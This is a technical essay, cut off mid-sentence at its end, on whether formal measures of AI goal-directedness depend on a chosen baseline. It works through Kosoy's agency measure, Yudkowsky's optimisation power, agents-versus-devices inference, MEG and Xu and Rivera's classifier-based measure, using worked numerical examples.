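# Does dependence on a baseline show that goals are relative to the observer?

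## How does a formal measure read a goal off behaviour?

To ascribe a goal to a system is to claim that its behaviour aims at some result, for example that a chess program is trying to win or that a thermostat is trying to hold a room at 20 degrees. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to express such claims in formulas that take a description of behaviour and return a goal, along with a number for how effectively the system pursues it. Some of these formulas compare the system's success at a candidate goal with that of random alternatives. Someone has to specify what "random" means, and that specification is the baseline. Changing the baseline can change the goal that the formula returns for the same behaviour, and it is open to dispute whether this is a fact about goals or only about the formulas.

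The dispute has practical stakes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of her research on the mathematics of intelligent agents, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) gives two uses for a theory that can tell which systems are agents and of what kind. It could help us learn what people value by treating them as agents, and study agents that form by accident, through evolution or inside an AI system during training.

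### Policies, utilities and the intentional stance

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action for every history of observations and actions. The thermostat's policy is short: heat if the last reading was below 20, otherwise don't. A chess program's policy covers every position it could face, which is far too many to list. Because a policy also specifies what the system would do in situations that never arise, two systems with the same record of observations and actions can have different policies. The measures below take the whole policy as given.

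A utility function U assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. Because actions have uncertain results, we compare policies by their expected utility, which is the average of U over the possible courses of events, weighted by probability, and is written E(U|π) for a policy π (pi). If U is 1 for a day on which the room stays comfortable and 0 for any other day, and the thermostat's policy keeps the room comfortable nine days in ten, its expected utility is 0.9 per day. The probabilities come from a prior, a set of beliefs about the environment, which Kosoy writes as ζ (zeta).

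People usually ascribe goals without a formal measure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance works well for cats and chess programs, whose mechanisms are too intricate to follow, but adds little for a planet, whose motion the laws of physics already predict. A formal measure of goals is meant to determine when the stance helps with prediction and which desires to assign.

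### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Every policy maximises some utility function, so finding one that a system's policy maximises is not enough to identify the system's goal. As Kosoy points out, one can always choose a function that rewards following exactly the policy in question. Even a stone lying on a beach perfectly maximises a function that rewards lying exactly as it does. This report calls such a function a contrived utility function.

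There are other trivial ways to fit a goal to behaviour. Every system maximises a function that gives every course of events the same value. We can also keep the goal fixed and change the beliefs we attribute to the system. For example, a system that never moves is acting optimally for almost any goal if it believes that the slightest movement brings disaster.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from reasoning of this sort that nobody can ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone. In the same overview, Kosoy argues that one can, because a fit becomes informative once the measure also counts how hard the fit was to achieve and how complicated the goal had to be.

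### Kosoy's measure, step by step

Start with difficulty. Let ξ (xi) be the baseline, a probability distribution over alternative policies, and let π′ stand for a policy that ξ supplies at random. For a candidate utility function U, the agency measure g is

g(π|U) = −log₂ Pr over π′ from ξ of [ E(U|π′) ≥ E(U|π) ]

The expression in square brackets is the event that the random policy does at least as well by U as the system does. If half of the baseline policies do at least as well, g is 1 bit; if one in a thousand does, g is about 10 bits. Every policy scores the same under the trivial function, so the probability is 1 and g is 0, which rules that function out.

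The formula uses only the order of the expected utilities, so doubling U or adding 50 to it doesn't change g. This is useful because utilities have no natural unit or zero point. The drawback is that a system that barely beats the rest of the baseline gets the same g as one that beats it by a wide margin.

We cannot identify a goal from g alone, because the contrived function always gets the highest score. For any U, the system's own policy π does as well as itself, so the probability inside the logarithm is at least ξ(π), the probability that the baseline gives to π. Hence g can never exceed −log₂ ξ(π). The contrived function reaches this maximum because no other policy does as well under it.

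So the measure must penalise contrivance, and it does this using description complexity. The description complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen universal computer (one that can run any program). A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million. No algorithm computes K in general, so anything built on it can only be approximated. K also depends on the choice of computer, but Kosoy notes that switching computers changes it by no more than a constant.

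The goal score is g − K(U), and the utility function with the highest score is the best candidate for the system's goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot works in an office building and the baseline consists of 1,024 equally likely policies, including the robot's own.

| Candidate goal | Baseline policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
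| Everything is equally good | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Deliver parcels, but avoid the east stairs | 2 | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Do exactly what this robot does | 1 | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The delivery goal scores highest even though the robot is not the best possible courier, and up to three other policies in the baseline may do better at delivery. A test that accepted only maximisers would reject this goal. Under the goal score, the robot can count as a fairly good courier with some odd habits, because a utility function that also explains those habits takes more extra bits to specify than it adds to the score.

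Instead of naming one winner, Kosoy's proposal spreads weight over all the candidates:

weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr over π′ from ξ of [ E(U|π′) ≥ E(U|π) ]

The numerator halves a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description, which is a form of Occam's razor. The denominator raises the weight of goals at which the system does unusually well. Since 1 divided by the probability equals 2^g, the whole expression equals 2^(g − K(U)), and each extra bit of goal score doubles the weight. If the four goals in the table were the only candidates, delivery would get about 94 per cent of the total weight, indifference about 6 per cent, the fussy version of delivery under half a per cent, and the contrived function roughly one part in nine million.

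This formula only loosely resembles Bayes' theorem. The numerator acts as a prior, but the factor 2^g, which comes from the denominator, is not a likelihood. A likelihood would be the probability of the behaviour given the goal, and 2^g is not a probability because it is never less than 1. The mathematics also doesn't require one bit of simplicity to count as much as one bit of success. When a group of researchers took up the formulas, Kosoy told them she thought the definition of g was close to correct, with room for quibbles, but that the weighting was her best guess after a short time's thought and she was far from confident in it.

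### The baseline in Definition 1.6

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a more careful version of the measure in 2021 as Definition 1.6 of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that reason about a universe they are part of. The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because it represents beliefs with sets of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution used in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, a plan by a team in the SERI MATS research training programme, quotes the definition and restates it in words.

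The definition starts from a program G and the policy G* that the program in fact carries out. It uses a loss function L, which is a utility function turned upside down, so that low values are good. Imagine the universe with a different policy π in the place that G's policy occupies, and work out the loss to expect, given the prior ζ over ways the universe might be. Then

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr over π from ξ of [ loss with π ≤ loss with G* ]

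Kosoy and Appel call this quantity the program's physicalist intelligence. They define it relative to the prior, the loss function and a "baseline policy mixture", ξ, which may be any probability distribution over rules that map histories to actions. The dependence on a baseline is therefore explicit in the definition.

The three inputs to g play different roles, though. L is the candidate goal. ζ describes what the world might be like, and we can hope to interpret it as the agent's own beliefs. ξ describes a collection of policies that the system does not follow, and we cannot tell from the system's behaviour which collection is the right one.

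Kosoy and Appel say that it makes sense to use simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ. A simplicity baseline gives each policy π a probability of roughly 2^(−K(π)), so policies with shorter descriptions are more probable. The contrived function's g is then about K(π), since only the system's own policy does as well. Its description also takes about K(π) bits, because it has to spell out the policy in order to reward it. The two cancel, and the contrived function scores close to zero for every system. A clearly positive score for a goal U therefore shows something about the policy that the contrived function could not, namely that the baseline's probability of a policy doing this well at U is much lower than 2^(−K(U)).

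### Two earlier versions of the idea

Kosoy's own earlier proposal, which she called goal-directed intelligence, had the simplicity baseline built in. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least d bits when there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + d

Here D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ differ from the Solomonoff prior, a standard distribution that favours simple environments. This term closes the loophole of the doctored beliefs. Any program that matches the policy's performance must be at least d bits longer than the goal and the beliefs together. A critic objected that a thin wrapper turns any policy into a reward function that the policy maximises. Kosoy answered that such a function is about as complex as the policy, so d is near zero.

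The inequality contains no ξ, but it still compares π with all other policies and ranks them by length. Kosoy remarked that, for a fixed goal and prior, this amounts to giving each policy a probability that halves with every extra bit of complexity. One difficulty with the proposal is that "whatever policy is best for U, given ζ" is itself a short description of a policy, so excellent policies could look simple. Kosoy at first added penalties for computing time and memory to avoid this, but later concluded that description length could be enough on its own. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a similar worry about ADAM, her later measure, that strongly agentic programs might score low because explicit search algorithms are short.

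Both of Kosoy's definitions build on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposed a way to count in bits how hard a process has pushed the world towards the outcomes it prefers. The method needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure on the space of outcomes, which in a finite case can be a simple count. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over the share of the space that ranks at least as high as the outcome that occurred. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, gives the example of a process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. That outcome is in the top quarter, so the result is two bits.

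This way of measuring optimisation has needed a baseline since it was first proposed. Yudkowsky describes the number as how surprised an onlooker would be by such an outcome if there were no optimisation process around. Near the end of his list of refinements, he moves from outcomes to plans and considers how improbably high a plan's expected utility is relative to a measure over all possible plans. Replacing "plan" with "policy" and writing the measure as ξ gives Kosoy's g.

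Yudkowsky also uses message length to judge when the intentional stance is worth taking. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next; otherwise, nothing is gained by mentioning wants. A coin that always lands heads fails this second test, because "it always lands heads" describes its behaviour just as well without mentioning desire. He calls this test epistemic. He suggests that a sufficiently powerful mind might have no use for the intentional stance towards human beings, because it could model their brains as it would the moving parts of a machine.

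Another of Yudkowsky's remarks comes close to baseline dependence, in which the goal or degree of agency ascribed to fixed behaviour changes with the baseline. A solution that seems obvious to a human may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find, and harder still for a snail. People judging how impressive a solution is count only what lies above their own level of ability, whereas a comparison with random noise would also count the ability they take for granted. Yudkowsky treated this as a fact about human impressions and wanted to keep it separate from optimisation power proper, but random noise is also a baseline.

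A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared his measure with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Kosoy's g has the same limitation, which deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A high g means that the baseline would rarely match the system, but it doesn't show whether an agent with that goal would have behaved like this.

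*Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution, which can be read as beliefs about what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Readers were already disagreeing about this baseline in the paper's discussion. One found it odd that a measure of something in the world should rest on probabilities, which belong to whoever holds them. This reader called finding the default distribution "the entire problem", but still expected that there was a correct one. Another replied that Yudkowsky's number was always meant to be relative to a prior. On this view, more knowledge makes an optimiser's success less surprising to the person who has the knowledge, but does not change the optimiser.

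On the interest-relative reading, baseline dependence shows that goals themselves depend on the purposes of the person who ascribes them. On the fixable-flaw reading, the dependence is a defect in current measures that a better baseline or definition would remove.

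## How does the ascribed goal change with the baseline?

Suppose a robot can either move or rest at each of twenty steps, and it moves for the first ten and rests for the last ten. Consider three candidate goals, each a utility function that equals 1 if the robot meets a condition and 0 otherwise. "Move in the first half" requires it to move at all ten early steps, "rest in the second half" requires it to rest at all ten late steps, and "do both" requires both. Assume the first two goals take 6 bits each to describe and the third takes 12. The robot achieves all three, so we can't tell from its success alone which one it has.

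### Three baselines, three goals

With a uniform baseline, all 2²⁰ sequences of moving and resting are equally likely. A random robot moves throughout the first half with probability 1 in 2¹⁰, so g is 10 bits for "move". It is also 10 bits for "rest", and 20 bits for "do both", which only one of the 2²⁰ sequences achieves.

Suppose instead that the baseline robots move 90 per cent of the time, independently at each step. About 35 per cent of them move throughout the first half, so g for "move" falls to 10 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 1.5 bits. Only one in ten billion rests throughout the second half, so g for "rest" rises to 10 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 33.2 bits. If the baseline robots rest 90 per cent of the time, the two values swap.

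| Candidate goal | K(U) | Uniform: g | Uniform: score | 90% moving: g | 90% moving: score | 90% resting: g | 90% resting: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in the first half | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 33.2 | **27.2** |
| Rest in the second half | 6 | 10 | 4 | 33.2 | **27.2** | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Do both | 12 | 20 | **8** | 34.7 | 22.7 | 34.7 | 22.7 |

The robot's behaviour is the same throughout the table, but the goal ascribed to it is different for each baseline. If these are the only candidate goals, Kosoy's weighting gives "do both" about 89 per cent of the weight under the uniform baseline, and "rest" about 96 per cent when the baseline robots mostly move.

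Adding "move in the first half" to the goal "rest in the second half" costs 6 bits of description, so it raises the score only if moving for those ten steps is worth more than 6 bits against the baseline. It is worth that much when the baseline robots move less than about 66 per cent of the time, so the baseline doesn't have to be extreme to change the answer. The threshold depends on the description lengths, which are invented here. With the 90 per cent baseline, though, "rest" beats "do both" as long as mentioning the first half adds more than 1.5 bits to the description.

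A distribution can be uniform only over some list of options, and we can draw up that list in different ways. Suppose the robot's controller accepts ten commands. If nine drive it at different speeds and one stops it, a baseline robot that chooses uniformly among the commands moves 90 per cent of the time. If one drives it and nine make it stand still in different ways, the baseline robot rests 90 per cent of the time. All three baselines in the table are uniform over some list, so uniformity does not make one of them neutral or show that "do both" is the right answer.

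*Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals*, an essay on how to define intelligence without fixing a goal in advance, makes this point by citing Bertrand's paradox. Bertrand showed that the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how one picks the chord. The essay describes an observer who knows only Newtonian physics watching an agent whose goal is random in quantum-mechanical terms. The agent might seem to this observer to strongly prefer particular arrangements of matter, which are in fact quantum computers.

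Another natural baseline is inaction, one of the defaults considered in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. For this robot, inaction could mean resting at every step. Moving then has probability zero, so g is infinite for both "move" and "do both", and the goal score can't rank them.

A longer record can make the three baselines agree. If each half lasts forty steps and the description lengths stay the same, moving through the first half is worth about 6.1 bits even when the baseline robots move 90 per cent of the time. That is just enough to offset the extra description length, so "do both" now wins under all three baselines. But if the baseline robots move 99 per cent of the time, "do both" wins only when each half lasts more than 400 steps. If they all move throughout the first half, "rest" wins however long the run is.

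The agreement has a further problem. Only the sequence of actions the robot carried out satisfies "do both", so for this robot "do both" is the contrived utility function. It looks like a reasonable goal only because the behaviour is easy to describe.

### When the contrived function wins

A comment on *PreDCA*, an overview of Kosoy's protocol for an AI system that infers its user's utility function and acts on it, raises the same problem for humans. The commenter asked which baseline the protocol should use and considered one that is uniform over all action sequences. With that baseline, if a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, the formula seems to imply that the person's goal is to act exactly as that brain would act.

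To see when this happens, suppose that a system makes n choices between two options and that the baseline is uniform over all 2ⁿ sequences. Only one sequence does as well as the system by the contrived function, so g is n bits, the maximum. The function's description takes about K(π) bits, ignoring the few bits needed to say "reward this policy". Let U be the system's real goal, and let s be the shortfall, the number of bits by which g for U falls below n. Then

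score of the contrived function ≈ n − K(π)

score of the real goal = n − s − K(U)

and the contrived function wins when

s > K(π) − K(U)

The shortfall is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences that do at least as well by U as the system does. Mistakes and choices that don't affect U both increase it, because more sequences can then match the system's performance. In the twenty-step example, 2¹⁰ sequences satisfy "move in the first half", which gives a shortfall of 10 bits. "Do both" takes only 12 − 6 = 6 more bits to describe than "move", so "do both" beats "move".

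Real agents make mistakes, and over a long run these can add up to a huge shortfall. Suppose a system makes 10,000 binary choices and gets 95 per cent of them right by the standard of its real goal. Its mistakes are systematic, perhaps because it always misjudges the same kind of situation. The goal takes 50 bits to describe, and the whole policy, including the rule behind the mistakes, takes 300.

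About 2^2,858 sequences contain 500 mistakes or fewer, so the shortfall is about 2,858 bits and g for the real goal is about 7,142. Subtracting 50 bits for the description leaves a score of about 7,090. The contrived function scores 10,000 − 300 = 9,700, which is about 2,600 bits more. Each bit doubles the weight, so the real goal gets almost no weight.

The result depends on the mistakes following a pattern. If they were random, a description of the policy would have to list where they occurred, which takes about 2,858 bits. K(π) would then be a little over 2,900 bits, and the contrived function would score roughly the same as the real goal.

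The real goal can never beat the contrived function by much under this baseline. Suppose we rank all 2ⁿ sequences by how well they do according to U, starting with the best. The system's sequence is among the first 2ˢ. A program can reproduce the behaviour if it contains U and the sequence's position in the ranking, which takes about s bits to state. K(π) is therefore at most K(U) + s, plus an overhead that grows only with the logarithm of n. The real goal's advantage can't exceed that overhead, which is a few dozen bits in an example with 10,000 choices.

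This argument depends on K excluding computing time, because no physical computer could rank 2^10,000 sequences. A complexity measure that included time could leave the real goal with a larger lead when the system makes few mistakes. Including time wouldn't help with the system that is right 95 per cent of the time if the 300-bit program that produces its behaviour also runs quickly.

The problem didn't arise for the office robot in the previous section because its small baseline capped g at 10 bits, well below the length of the contrived function's description. When the baseline includes every action sequence, the maximum g rises by one bit with each binary choice, but the program that produces the behaviour doesn't have to get longer.

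The commenter was therefore right to worry, although comparing the number of actions with the size of the brain isn't quite the right test. Passing it shows only that the contrived function has a positive score, and the real goal's score may be growing too. A better test compares the shortfall with the difference in description length, which is 250 bits here. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the shortfall grows by about 0.29 bits per choice, so it exceeds that difference after roughly 900 choices. A person makes far more choices than that, though a person's policy would also take far more than 300 bits to describe.

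One reply to the comment argued that the condition about bits might be unnecessary. With N actions available at each step, the reply reasoned, specifying one more action adds one symbol to the program, and hence 1 to K(U), while dividing the probability in the weighting formula by N. For N greater than 2, the weight would then grow without limit. This underestimates the length of the description. Specifying one of N equally likely actions takes log₂ N bits, and g also rises by log₂ N, so listing a patternless sequence gives no advantage. The contrived function benefits only if some program can produce the actions from fewer bits than a list of them would take. The reply also proposed a simplicity baseline as the solution, which does keep the contrived function's score close to zero.

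### Degree, ranking and collapse

The examples so far show three kinds of baseline dependence that are easy to confuse. A new baseline can change the degree of agency ascribed to a system, change which candidate goal ranks highest, or reduce the measure to the contrived function. Only the change in ranking directly supports the interest-relative reading.

Changing the baseline can change a goal's score without changing which goal is ascribed. If the baseline robots move 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, the score for "rest in the second half" rises from 27.2 to 60.4, but "rest" is still the best candidate. Only the score can change in Definition 1.6 of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), because the loss function there is fixed. The ascribed goal can change only when we compare several loss functions.

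Yudkowsky's measure likewise takes the preference ordering as given. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader pointed out that a program can now play provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. The reader thought the argument under discussion seemed to imply that playing checkers requires no optimisation power, since a computer can do it as deterministically as water runs downhill. Even if we accept that implication, the program is playing for the same result as before, though its moves are less impressive compared with what a solved game makes possible.

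A change of degree does affect the goal in one case, when it lowers the leading candidate's score below that of the trivial function, which values everything equally. For example, if a second robot moves at all twenty steps and "keep moving" takes 6 bits to describe, its goal score is 14 under the uniform baseline. If the baseline robots move 90 per cent of the time, g is only about 3 bits and the score is about −3. The trivial function scores −1 under any baseline if its description takes 1 bit, so it now scores higher than "keep moving", and the robot no longer seems to have a goal.

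Collapse into the contrived function, by contrast, doesn't require observers to disagree. Everyone who uses the uniform baseline gets the same unhelpful answer, for a careless human as well as for a machine with a systematic fault. The contrived function only repeats what the system does, so they learn nothing from it about what the system is trying to achieve. The fixable-flaw reading is correct here, because this is a defect in a particular measure and not evidence that goals depend on the observer. The defect does rule out the uniform baseline, which many people would try first in the hope of being neutral.

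Two people can agree on the robot's policy, the candidate goals, the description lengths and the formula, and still rank the goals differently because they compare the robot with different populations. They then ascribe different goals to it, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Someone who thinks only one of them is right needs a reason to prefer that person's baseline.

A defender of Kosoy's approach could object that the robot is too simple to be a fair test. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that there is "no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock", and she expects the inferred utility function to be stable only for policies with a high degree of agency. She is discussing a change in the universal computer that defines description complexity, not a change in ξ, but a defender could say the same about ξ. The robot's whole behaviour fits into 12 bits,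 which makes it more like a rock than a chess player.

The ranking can change for a chess player too. Suppose a strong chess program also tends to keep its bishops, and "win" and "keep the bishops" each take 8 bits to describe. Against a baseline of random legal play, winning is worth many bits and is easily the better explanation. If the baseline instead consists of programs that all play to win, and half of them play at least as well as this one, winning is worth only 1 bit and scores 1 − 8 = −7. If only one of these programs in 1,024 keeps its bishops at least as reliably, that habit is worth 10 bits and scores 10 − 8 = 2, so "keep the bishops" becomes the better explanation.

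This second baseline is a strange choice for identifying a chess program's goal, because it already assumes that goal. Kosoy's preference for simplicity baselines would exclude it, or at least give such programs little weight. But a high degree of agency didn't keep the program's ascribed goal stable, since the degree of agency itself depends on the baseline. To guarantee stability, we would have to limit which baselines we may use, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* recommends simplicity priors without making them part of Definition 1.6.

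## Do other measures of agency also depend on a comparison?

Definition 1.6 explicitly takes a baseline, so baseline dependence might be specific to Kosoy's approach. We can check this against five other formal accounts of agency or goal-directedness published between 2018 and 2024. Three score a system against alternatives, and two have no baseline. Most of the experiments used small simulated worlds, and none involved a current AI system, so they are more useful for understanding the formulas than for judging today's models.

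### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. The method uses a record of what the system observed and did to compare the hypothesis that it is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a device. An agent chooses the actions that best serve some goal, apart from occasional errors, while a device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs without reference to any goal. The program AlphaGo contains a neural network that plays go well by simply reacting to the position on the board. Describing the network as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. But saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.

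Each hypothesis is really a whole class. The probability of the record given an agent is an average over possible goals and error rates, and the probability given a device is an average over possible input-output rules. If we consider the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [ P(record | agent) + P(record | device) ]

The class of devices serves as a baseline here, because a system counts as an agent only to the extent that devices fit its behaviour badly.

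Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. The candidate goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. A device could react only to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. In the table below, misfit is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a hypothesis assigns to the record, so lower is better. The odds follow from the difference between the two misfits.

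| Behaviour | Device misfit | Agent misfit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

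The triangle's inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than its direct trip to the magenta one. The triangle wasted thirty steps, but the blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule is an even worse explanation of the route than a clumsy agent is.

The random walk shows how much the result depends on which hypotheses are compared. Giving all four directions equal probability at each move produces a misfit of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower, and so better, than the misfit of either hypothesis. The formula still returns a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. If we added pure chance as a third hypothesis with the same starting probability, its probability would be about 95 per cent and that of "device" would drop to about 5 per cent.

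In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The misfit was 64.5 for devices and 92.1 for agents with a fixed goal, which favours a device by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues instead assumed that agents occasionally change their minds, the misfit for agents fell to 30.3, which makes it overwhelmingly likely that an agent produced the trajectory. The class of devices was the same in both calculations, so the result depends as much on the assumptions about agents as on the alternatives they are compared with.

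The gridworld devices were chosen for convenience, and a more principled class is hard to find. One option is to include every computable device and halve its weight for each extra bit in its description. But a device can contain a planning program together with a goal, so any agent can be redescribed as a device using a fixed number of extra bits. The agent hypothesis can then never have an advantage larger than that number of bits. A similar limit applied in the previous section to how far a real goal could outscore the contrived utility function.

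Orseau and colleagues therefore considered a prior that also penalises devices for slow computation. This creates the opposite problem, since agents aren't penalised for the computation they use in planning, and everything may start to look like an agent. They suggested doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal to correct this, but no fact about the system under study makes two the right factor.

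Unlike Kosoy's comparison, the one in this measure doesn't affect which of two goals an agent is more likely to have. To find that out, we multiply each goal's prior weight by the probability that an agent with that goal would have produced the record, and then compare the results. The devices aren't part of this calculation. A new class of devices can therefore change whether the triangle counts as an agent, but not whether, as an agent, it is more likely to be seeking blue balloons or green ones.

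### Prediction compared with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a system's policy, its environment and a candidate utility function U, MEG measures how much better we can predict the system's actions by supposing that it pursues U than by guessing at random.

Supposing that a system pursues U doesn't yet tell us what it will do, since it may pursue U badly. For each level of expected utility that is possible in the environment, MEG therefore uses the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. From these model policies, MEG selects the one that best predicts the actual system:

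MEG(π|U) = max over π* of the average of Σ [ ln π*(a) − ln(1/N) ]

Here π* is one of the model policies, a is the action the system takes, N is the number of actions available to it, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

If a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time, the best model policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actions is −0.50. The average for a coin toss is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from U. Kosoy's g would give the mouse that runs away zero, since every policy gets at least as much cheese as it does.

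MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid in which the system must reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. In one experiment they made the goal region larger and measured the optimal policy for each size. They calculated MEG for the true reward, the utility function that defines the task, and then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicts the policy.

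| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls as the number of goal squares rises from one to three, because an easier task can be done well in more ways, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. Kosoy's g follows the same logic. The small rise in the score at four squares doesn't fit this explanation, and the paper describes the trend as a decrease without discussing the rise. The best utility function found by the search keeps a high score because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the function found by the search scored lower than the true reward,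 which is possible because the search guarantees only a lower bound.

The other experiment varied how often the policy acted at random. When 10 per cent of its actions were random, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the highest-scoring utility function found. At 50 per cent, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. At 70 per cent, they were below 0.01 and about 0.1, and the true reward's score stayed below 0.01 at higher rates. At an error rate of only 10 per cent, the policy was still nearly optimal for the true reward, yet another function scored more than ten times as high. Taking the highest-scoring function as the system's goal would therefore identify the wrong goal.

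MEG doesn't penalize complicated utility functions. To exclude the contrived function, we can define U only over variables such as the system's position on the grid, and not over its actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score is highly sensitive to the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, and a system can get a misleadingly low score if it is strongly directed at something we didn't think to measure.

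The uniform policy appears explicitly in the formula as the term ln(1/N), which is the same for every candidate goal and so can't affect their order. But uniformity is also implicit in the model policies. Wherever the goal makes several actions equally good, the most random policy chooses evenly among them, and what counts as "evenly" depends on how we list the actions.

For the robot from the previous section, which moves for ten steps and then rests for ten, MEG in bits gives the same values as g if utility depends only on whether the robot moves. "Move in the first half" and "rest in the second half" tie when the controller has one command for moving and one for resting. "Rest in the second half" scores much higher when there are nine commands for driving and one for stopping, and "move in the first half" scores much higher when those numbers are swapped. The combined goal always scores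 highest because MEG doesn't penalize its longer description.

The two measures agree because each goal is all-or-nothing and the robot achieves it. Both then equal log(1/p), where p is the probability that random commands would achieve the goal. MEG therefore depends on the baseline, as Kosoy's measure does, even though its definition seems to set a single baseline.

In Orseau and colleagues' model, agents also choose evenly among equally good actions. If the goals "move" and "rest" start with equal weight, they are equally probable when the robot has two commands. With nine driving commands, "rest" becomes about 3.5 billion times more probable than "move". This ratio can depend on a uniform distribution inside the model of agents, but not on the class of devices.

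### Sampled rewards and sampled policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, make the comparison between two ways of producing policies. One way is to pick a policy at random. Another is to assign a random reward to every possible move in the environment and find a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards. A further variant assigns rewards to only some of the moves and close to none to the rest. Such sparse rewards take the place of Kosoy's preference for simple utility functions, because it takes less information to specify a few rewards than to specify all of them. Their measure is a ratio:

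G(π) = Pr(π | more goal-directed sampling) / Pr(π | less goal-directed sampling)

An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million, so random choice produces each of them about once in a million tries. If optimising random rewards produces a particular policy once in a thousand tries, its G is about 1,000. We can't usually calculate these probabilities, because there are too many possible reward functions. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from the more goal-directed source, then G is p/(1 − p).

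They began with 10,000 random environments of this size, each of which let the system stay where it was. The most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy stayed put. Policies that moved on and kept many other states within reach looked more like the products of optimisation. This clue depends on the structure of the environment. In environments where each action led to other states with random probabilities, 10,000 random reward functions produced optimal policies that were spread almost evenly, with none appearing more than three times. Every G in such an environment is close to 1, so this measure could not detect even a perfect optimiser.

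In Taxi, a simulation in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger, policies trained on the normal reward got high ratings when the alternative was a random policy. When the alternatives were sparse and dense rewards, the classifier assigned the same kind of policy a near-zero probability of having come from the sparse ones. This gap suggests that the ratings depend on the baseline, but the tests also differed in training length, with only ten episodes for the policies in the first and 20,000 for those in the second.

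Xu and Rivera call their Taxi tests inconclusive. In one check that failed, they altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the cab got stuck in loops, but the ratings barely changed. This suggests that the classifier was tracking how often the cab stayed put.

They then fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from a single random token in each text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell these copies apart, and it also put models trained on a different set of problems in the right order. The experiment is evidence that the sparsity of a training signal detectably changes a model's activations. It doesn't test whether this change indicates goal-directedness, which is inferred by analogy with the smaller environments.

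The paper also contains a short discussion of better baselines. Random policies are a very poor comparison for highly coherent ones, it argues, because a classifier could separate them so easily that its answers would pile up near 0 and 1. The proposed solution is to split the ratio into steps:

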